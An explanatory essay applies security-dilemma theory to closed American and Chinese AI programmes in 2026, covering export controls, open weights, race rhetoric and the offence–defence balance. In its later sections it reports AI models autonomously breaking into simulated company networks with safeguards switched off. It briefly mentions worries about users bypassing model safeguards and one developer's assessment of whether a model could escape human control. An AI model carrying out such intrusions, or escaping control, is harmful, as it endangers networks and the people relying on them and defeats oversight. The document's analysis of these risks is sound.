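# Closed national AI programmes and the security dilemma between states

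## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. It can arise even when no state wants a war. A government that fears its neighbour buys weapons. The neighbour cannot be sure of that government's intentions, so it buys weapons too, and both end up poorer and more frightened. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since about 1950 to explain arms races, the outbreak of the First World War and much of the Cold War.

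The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic strength, and both have reasons to keep their best work from each other. An AI programme is closed when a state keeps its models, methods, chips or staff from foreigners. The security dilemma is relevant to closed programmes because whether they make war between states more or less likely depends a great deal on how the rival interprets them.

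### Herz and Butterfield

The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz, a German exile who became a political scientist in the United States. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), Herz described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group has to worry about attack, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition for power continues. Herz thought the problem was as old as human society and that the nuclear stand-off of 1950 was its most extreme form.

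Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge diplomatic historian, reached almost the same idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published in 1950, he observed that people see only the enemy's sins during a war, but historians writing long afterwards often find two parties, each half in the right, whom a "terrible predicament" had set against each other. According to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), Butterfield traced that predicament to "Hobbesian" fear, named after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described life without government as a war of all against all. Butterfield developed the idea in *History and Human Relations*, one of the books of Christian reflection he wrote after the Second World War (Hall 2002, *History, Christianity and diplomacy*).

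Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether states can escape the security dilemma. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders could overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz believed that adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile acts as defensive replies to their own. Herz later lost confidence that the United States, at least, would manage this. Their contemporary Hans Morgenthau was more pessimistic than either, and thought that people follow their interests and emotions even when they know better. Letting a rival see more of what a state is doing might help a lot if Herz was right, but if Butterfield was, fear will still affect how the rival interprets whatever it sees.

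### From anarchy to counter-arming

The standard account came later, in Jervis's (1978) *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. It starts from anarchy, which in this field means only that no world government exists to make and enforce laws. A state that disarms in reliance on another's promise has no authority to appeal to if the other side breaks it. This might matter little among states content with what they have, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a state is content, and it may not stay so. Leaders change their minds or lose office, and a government cannot bind its successors, so a prudent state arms as a precaution.

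A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves that are as harmless. Britain before 1914 lived on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis grants that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but says the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that in any quarrel the British navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade.

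A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that other governments know it too. If another state then protests or arms, the government concludes that the state was planning something hostile. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. In that exchange, neither man acknowledged that Moscow might be honestly afraid. When two governments both reason this way, each responds to the other's precautions with more of its own, and each treats the other's response as evidence of hostile intent.

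The severity of a security dilemma depends on what a state stands to lose if it trusts another state and is wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had revealed himself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to supervise its neighbours' internal politics. Americans arguing over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how much they stood to lose. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who believe this cannot wait for good evidence of what the other side is doing.

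### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Anarchy is constant, but arms races and wars come and go, so something else must vary. Jervis singled out two variables.

The offence–defence balance is how easy attack is compared with defence, given the technology of the day. It involves two questions. The first is whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar that the rival spends on attack. If it offsets more than a dollar, each round of arming calls for a smaller reply than the last and the arms race dies down. The second is whether, with the forces already at hand, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis is dangerous even between two states that would both prefer peace, because each has to fear that the other is about to attack. No defence can protect a city from nuclear weapons, but a state whose missiles would survive a first strike can destroy the attacker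 in return, so the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

The other variable is distinguishability, which is how well an outsider can tell defensive uses of a technology from offensive ones, or civilian uses from military ones. Forts cannot move, so a state that owns little else shows its neighbours that it does not plan to attack, and they get some warning if it starts to buy mobile heavy artillery. States can also agree to ban offensive weapons, but only if they can identify them, which they often can't. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, can only hit an enemy that comes within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover the battlefield. Jervis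 still thought that rough distinctions were possible in many cases. He judged, for instance, that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

The two variables together give four situations. Jervis found a close historical match only for the first. He pointed to most of history for the second, invented a case for the third, and described a hypothetical Europe for the fourth. The examples below for the last three therefore draw on episodes he discussed under other headings.

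| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | 1. Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 | 2. A dilemma, but a milder one. Europe from about 1660 to 1740 |
| **Outsiders can tell** | 3. No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. France and Germany in 1940 | 4. Doubly stable. The Pacific after the naval treaties of 1922 |

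In the first situation, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early. Before the First World War, Bismarck's quick, easy victories had persuaded Europe's leaders that attacking worked. They armed heavily and fixed their alliances in advance, and once war seemed likely, each side believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation. The example fits imperfectly, because the same powers had come through several earlier crises without a war, and Jervis admitted that his theory does not easily explain why.

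The second situation is the usual one. Fortresses favour the defender, which limits the danger, but the armies that support them can also besiege other states' fortresses, so intentions stay unclear. From about 1660 until at least 1740, European fortresses regained much of the advantage they had lost to artillery. States in this position can safely react slowly, and can often be secure with fewer arms than their rivals.

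For his third case, Jervis imagined two powers that keep their nuclear missiles in submarines when submarines have become easy to hunt. A peaceful state could show good faith by not building anti-submarine weapons, though it would be strongly tempted to build them. The Western Front in 1940 was somewhat similar. Most nations at the interwar talks had agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. German armour defeated France, which had relied on its fortified line. A visible difference between offensive and defensive arms gives a peaceful state useful warning, but it may still lose.

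The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came near the fourth situation for a time. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, and neither could then easily attack the other at home. Jervis's own example was Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, which he thought would have belonged here if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. The countries and weapons were the same as in the first situation, but a mistaken belief about whether attack would work put Europe in the most dangerous position instead of the safest. Governments are at least as likely to be mistaken about a technology as new as AI.

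### Fear or greed

Jervis's spiral model describes competition between states that would both have settled for what they had. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, because states that want only security can still drive each other into competition. If the spiral model applies, the remedy is reassurance. In the rival deterrence model, the adversary wants more than it has and takes restraint for weakness, so the remedy is to arm and stand firm.

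Each remedy does harm when the other model is correct. In the 1930s, British governments treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. This policy might have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but with Hitler's Germany it "helped destroy Europe", as Jervis put it. France had been warier from the start. It kept a larger army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, which in the 1920s may have fed hostility that it could have avoided.

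Frightened states and greedy ones mostly behave alike. Both arm, object to the other side's weapons, and reply in kind when confronted. In January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, rightly concluded that Hitler could not want more forces for defence, because Germany's were already too strong for anyone to attack. In 1930 a Japanese spokesman had reasoned in much the same way about the United States, which was holding Japan to 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers when Japan wanted 70. He argued that the United States would insist on the extra margin only to keep open the possibility of attack. It is much less clear that he was right, though the argument is equally persuasive in both cases. Conciliation would distinguish the two types, since a frightened state should relax and a greedy one should take what it can get, but it is dangerous to try on a state that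 may turn out to be greedy.

In Glaser's terms, which are now common, a security-seeking state would expand only to make itself safer, while a greedy state would expand even if it were already safe. Some states are both greedy and afraid, and an outsider may find it impossible to tell which motive is at work. Jervis therefore thought the old question of whether Germany in 1914 wanted world power or only to protect its position was somewhat misleading, since its leaders saw war as the best route to either.

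The distinction also allows the objection that a state facing a real aggressor has no dilemma and should arm. Butterfield met a version of this in 1953, when he urged the West to treat the Soviet Union like any other great power. Hall records that *Life* magazine attacked him for it and that the historian Charles Webster hinted darkly at his "curious conception of Hitler". The objection seems correct for such cases. Reassurance would not have satisfied Germany in 1939, and the security dilemma explains only wars that nobody wanted. But a government usually has to choose its policy before it knows which type of state it is dealing with. If the rival is both greedy and frightened, threats may deter it from aggression but also make it more afraid.

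### What AI adds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. Either might give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower its rivals and their nuclear deterrents. It is uncertain whether AI can do that. But a government that thinks it can will, like the hydrogen bomb's supporters, believe it must not come second, and it will react to even faint signs of a rival's progress.

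A state in a security dilemma may also consider attacking. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall one that the attacker believes is imminent, as the general staffs of 1914 hoped to do. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even if the rival poses no threat today. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that regarded war as inevitable would be foolish enough to leave the enemy "the choice of time and occasion". A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage in a few years could find the second remark more convincing.

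A government that closes its AI programme probably sees this as a defensive measure, since closure protects its models from theft and takes nothing from other states. Closure could even calm a rival, which has nothing definite to be alarmed about if it never hears of a breakthrough. But closure also hides what the programme is doing. Jervis expected inspection to ease the dilemma between states that would each cooperate if they trusted the other to, because inspection settles immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. A closed programme offers a rival neither reassurance nor warning. The rival may also reason that a state preparing a surprise would close its laboratories in the same way. Closure could therefore either lower a rival's fear or raise it.

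## How closed the American and Chinese programmes are, and whether they are racing

Companies build most of the leading AI models in both the United States and China, and each government tries to control parts of what they do, so neither country has a single programme that it could open or close as a whole. A state can keep four things from foreigners: trained models, research methods, chips and the computing power they provide (compute), and people. As of the end of 2026, the American government restricts chips more than anything else and has begun to intervene in the release of models. China still lets its companies give away many of their strongest models, but it has drafted rules that could limit this.

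### Models

American companies mostly sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to themselves. Customers can query the models but cannot copy them or examine their inner workings. The companies also do not release some models at all. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, mentions reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, fear that their unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Foreigners cannot judge unreleased models by using them, as they can with released ones.

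The American government took a larger part in decisions about releasing AI models from June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly rules out its use as authority for compulsory licensing.

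Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), so it switched the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could bypass the models' safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's response to those concerns. Two weeks after the letter, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that outsiders did not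 know exactly what Anthropic had changed.

The episode was short, and it is weak evidence of a wish to shut China out, since the order applied to all foreigners and the stated worry was misuse. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. But the order had few if any precedents, as the former State Department lawyer Egan (2026) pointed out in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and customers abroad learned that one letter from Washington could cut off their access to an American model.

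At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model that month only to a small set of approved customers. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes this as confirmation that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system. The administration reportedly completed the scheme's rules in early August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the rules covered, or whether they stopped American companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). American allies presumably could not be sure either.

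China, by contrast, began with a more open approach. Leading companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) have released major open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run and modify. Beijing spent years encouraging such releases to gain influence abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In July 2026, however, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

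On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and another of technologies that need official approval for export. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the draft puts two kinds of AI technology on the prohibited list: the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

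The draft leaves much unrestricted. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that the exemption protects past releases better than future ones. If a company needs a licence to publish a new model's weights, Beijing can stop the release, even under a simplified procedure. Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the final rules arrive, exporters must register certain transfers.

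Chinese companies have also chosen to become more selective about releasing their models. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, and that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages.

### Research methods

Frontier developers in the United States treat their training methods as trade secrets, with or without government encouragement. Trump's June order made it national policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries. The NSA's test results will be classified, so foreign governments will not be able to see the American government's measurements of its companies' models. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

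China's draft does not restrict published papers, and Chinese inventors hold about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, according to UN figures cited by the Global Times. Patents provide some openness because they have to describe the invention, though they are probably a poor guide to how a laboratory trains its best model. The draft provides no openness about the military and government systems on its prohibited list, which are the ones American officials would most like to know about.

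A foreign engineer can download, test and alter an open-weight Chinese model without learning what data its makers used or which dangers they looked for. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. This has started to change. Tencent published 81 pages on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders for severe risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

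### Chips and computing power

American restrictions are tightest on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, although the bureau had stopped enforcing some newer rules. The law firm Greenberg Traurig traced the requirement to November 2023 and explained that it covers these companies in any country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by taking delivery outside China.

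Yet in January 2026 the same bureau had made it easier to send some chips to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The Federal Register (2026) sets out demanding conditions. The use must not be military, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users, since an AI laboratory can rent chips over the internet without owning them. The exporter must also give the government a list of any remote users in China or with Chinese parent companies. American officials therefore learn something about who is computing what in China, which they would not learn under a complete ban.

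The controls seem to be partly effective. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but says Chinese rivals keep finding ways round them. China has less to withhold in return, because its companies are the ones that want foreign chips. But its October draft restricts exports of design technology for certain stacked AI chips and for three-dimensional flash memory, as well as some technology for computing clusters.

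### People

At least in public, both governments have restricted contact between researchers less than they have restricted trade in chips. American export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a control on a model can apply to the foreign engineers who built it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied to the company's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A lasting order of that kind would seriously affect American laboratories, which employ many researchers from abroad, but this one was lifted in less than three weeks.

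The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain them. This was advice rather than a ban, although a Chinese executive might not feel free to ignore it. Neither country has publicly done anything like what the United States did in the Second World War, when it moved its atomic bomb designers to a guarded site in New Mexico and censored their letters.

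### What gets through

Open weights are the largest exception to the two programmes' secrecy. Anyone abroad can download and adapt a published Chinese model, which has helped these models spread outside China, according to TechRepublic. AsiaOne reports that their use has grown since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in early 2025 because they are cheap and increasingly capable. Companies in both countries withhold some of their best work, so the published models do not show how far the strongest Chinese system is behind the strongest American one.

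In July 2026 the Trivium China Podcast observed that Washington was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models in the United States while Beijing was moving to limit their spread abroad. Neither government can do much about models that are already out. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

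Knowledge also passes from the United States to China, often without the owner's consent. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one and doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Espionage takes more effort but can yield more. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think spying would make any lead in AI short-lived.

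American officials can download the best published Chinese models and examine them directly, while Chinese officials can only query the best American models unless somebody steals the weights. The Chinese government therefore probably knows less about American capabilities than the American government knows about Chinese ones.

### Whether there is a race

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and it began because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. It was secret and state-run, so the Commission was in effect proposing a fully closed programme.

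The Trump administration has adopted more of the proposal's language than its substance. It called its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and the June 2026 order uses the phrase "global AI dominance". Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and competing private companies still build the frontier models. The government has also allowed some chip sales to China and has regulated the companies through letters and requests, an approach Axios called ad hoc. These public measures make a secret sprint to AGI unlikely, unless it is so well hidden that they are not evidence either way.

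Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge and concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and stand to gain if the government fears China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical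 rivals".

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that the October draft controls were a regular part of managing technology trade and did not target any country. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, was blunter in the Global Times. He complained that "certain countries" hold back Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology, and he did not want China's most advanced technologies "cherry-picked" by them. Another researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, said the AI listings would prevent proliferation and protect "national security and international peace". American officials could have said much the same about their chip rules. Like Acheson's assurance about NATO, the ministry's would satisfy only someone who already trusted the speaker.

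Chinese statements about the dangers of AI are mixed. Thorbecke quotes Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, as saying that no company, industry or country could make AI safe by itself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that self-improving AI systems would require international cooperation to keep the world safe. In September 2026 Beijing added loss of human control to the risks in its AI safety framework and opened a dialogue on advanced AI with Washington. But Thorbecke also writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering. She thinks they may take the risk of losing control seriously anyway, because a machine that nobody controls would threaten the Communist Party's grip on power.

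Some evidence does point to a race. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and nobody disputes that China wants to lead. Leading in AI is a broader aim than reaching superintelligence first, and a government can pursue it through factories, hospitals and cheap exports. But Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. According to AsiaOne, the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos has worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. The security dilemma would predict this reaction even if China had no ambition to dominate anyone.

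The comparison with the nuclear arms race has also become less reassuring. Since June the American government has intervened in the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI, and China has proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Most outside scholars can observe only public behaviour, which a government that had decided on a secret sprint would try to keep unchanged. The available evidence is best read as showing that China is not racing, but a nervous American official could accept that reading and still feel unsafe.

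Rendall and colleagues worry less about whether the US and China are racing than about the effect of saying they are. If Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, China may feel compelled to join one. Officials in Beijing have reason to take the claim seriously, because they can read the Commission's recommendation and the president's slogans, and chip controls have already affected China. The best evidence that no Manhattan Project exists is the disorder in Washington's actual policy, but that disorder is harder to interpret from abroad, and Beijing could easily mistake it for concealment.

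## Whether AI favours attack, and whether a rival can tell

An official in Beijing or Washington judging the other side's AI has to ask both of Jervis's questions, whether it is a weapon and whether it would beat the available defences. The first is easier to answer for AI, but the answer is not encouraging.

### What an outsider can see

AI is harder to classify as offensive or defensive than the guns and tanks that delegates discussed at the interwar disarmament talks. A model that can write a company's software can usually find flaws in it too, and the work is the same until someone either repairs a flaw or uses it to break in. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks that used tools originally meant for "red teaming", in which a friendly team attacks a network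 to test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that developing AI for defence may speed up offence. AI for planning is also hard to classify, since a model that can schedule a supermarket's deliveries can help to schedule an army's.

AI capability is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that states cannot count AI as they count planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A model is a file that its owner can copy onto as many machines as are available, and two files of the same size may differ greatly in ability. Even testers with full access are sometimes surprised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on a simulated company network that it expected to resist AI attackers for some time. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute tried them, as Constantin (2026)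 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A foreign intelligence service would presumably judge a model's ability less accurately. If it tested the public version, it would also be testing a weaker attacker than the owner has, because developers add safeguards against misuse that they can switch off for themselves.

Data centres are easier to find than models, but it is hard to tell what they are used for. An analyst with satellite pictures can measure the building, estimate its electricity use from the power lines and cooling equipment, and roughly guess the number of chips inside. The pictures do not show what the chips are doing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one month and to search another country's software for flaws the next, without any change to the building. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The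 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contrast this with nuclear technology, which has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses.

A few distinctions between attack and defence still hold. Jervis thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret stock of software flaws fits that description. A government that reports flaws so that software makers can fix them gives up the chance to exploit them. But a rival sees only the reported flaws and cannot know how many the government has kept secret.

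Physical weapons are easier for a rival to detect than cyber weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, observes that even a brilliant AI-designed weapon needs factories, production processes and many organisational decisions before an army can use it, and outsiders can see some of these. A new drone fleet or a large network of undersea sensors would probably give a rival months or years of warning, whereas a cyberattack might give none. It is less certain that a state could reassure others by not building such systems. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, explains that defensive realists think states may be able to infer intentions from the forces that others choose, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because an aggressor has every reason to hide what it wants.

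### Why more investment may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence–defence balance depends on how much the two sides invest, even when the ratio between their investments stays the same, as well as on the technology of the day. Scholars have mostly treated the balance as a fixed property of that technology. Investment levels matter for AI because, if software can look for flaws around the clock, attackers and defenders can both search far more, much as if their budgets had grown.

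Their simplest illustration is a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker goes round it, so a defender who builds all of it gets much more than twice the protection. Before 1940, France fortified part of its eastern frontier but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. The German plan depended on that gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have defended itself noticeably better.

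Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. Growth in investment favours attack if F rises as A and D increase in a fixed ratio, and defence if F falls.

In their cyber model, success is the number of "zero days" the attacker acquires, meaning flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. The software contains N flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, one for each unit of effort, and a flaw that both sides find is worthless to the attacker because the defender repairs it. The expected number of zero days is then

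E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the expression is the share the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides make equal efforts. With two units of effort each, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days. The expected number peaks at 2.5 with five units each, falls back to 1.6 with eight, and reaches zero with ten, because the defender has then found every flaw.

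Ground invasions follow a similar curve. An attacker can mass troops at a few points, while a defender who doesn't know where the attack will come has to spread out. As both sides add troops, breakthroughs at first get bigger. But a front has limited room, and once the defender can hold every point in strength, surprise gains the attacker little. The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 succeeded partly because deception had made the Germans guard many beaches. Had both armies been much larger, the Germans could more easily have defended all the likely landing sites.

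The later advantage to defence appears only if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because large numbers of interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, about ten missiles out of 100 will get through. If both sides build ten times as many, about 100 will get through, so the attacker keeps gaining as both forces grow. Drone swarms are harder to judge, because defending drones can coordinate closely, hover, and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the airspace round a target.

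The cyber model also rests on two assumptions that AI could make false, which could favour either attack or defence. The first is that no new flaws appear during the search, but AI writes new code, which has its own flaws. The second is that the two sides search independently. If both use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Closed programmes probably reduce this benefit, because a state whose AI model is better than any its rival's defenders can obtain will find flaws they miss.

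Another condition is that defenders invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to poorly protected organisations and points out that an attacker who invests will beat a defender who does not. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each barrier. The paper says that AI's effect on that ratio is hard to predict. Defenders have one advantage in that they can slow everything down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

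### The cyber evidence from 2026

AI systems became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. The institute then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports on the hardest so far, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models built or repaired their own tools as they went. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost less than $168, by Constantin's account.

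A $168 attack is alarming, but the institute tested only the attacker's side. It switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the test shows that a given amount of attack has become much cheaper, with the defender's effort held constant. A defender could spend the same amount on attacking its own network first, then close whatever holes the model found. A simulated company is also a poor stand-in for a military command system whose operators expect attack from a foreign state.

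Tests on real software and hardware suggest that AI models still cannot break the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, which the company calls "elite". This offers a defence ministry some reassurance, though perhaps not for long, because GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and attacks more cheaply.

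The number of known flaws has grown too. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These figures are weak evidence about war because they cover flaws that somebody has found and reported, while a state preparing for war would rely on flaws it had kept secret and would save them until it attacked.

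In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender discovers it. In practice, somebody has to write the repair and every user has to install it. If repairs lag well behind discoveries, the shift towards defence will come later than it does in the model. Armed forces might patch their own systems faster than companies do, or much more slowly.

For most of the year, defenders seemed to be coping. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expected attacks to grow because defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers could. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks beginning in September. The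 attackers were using cheap models against old, familiar weaknesses.

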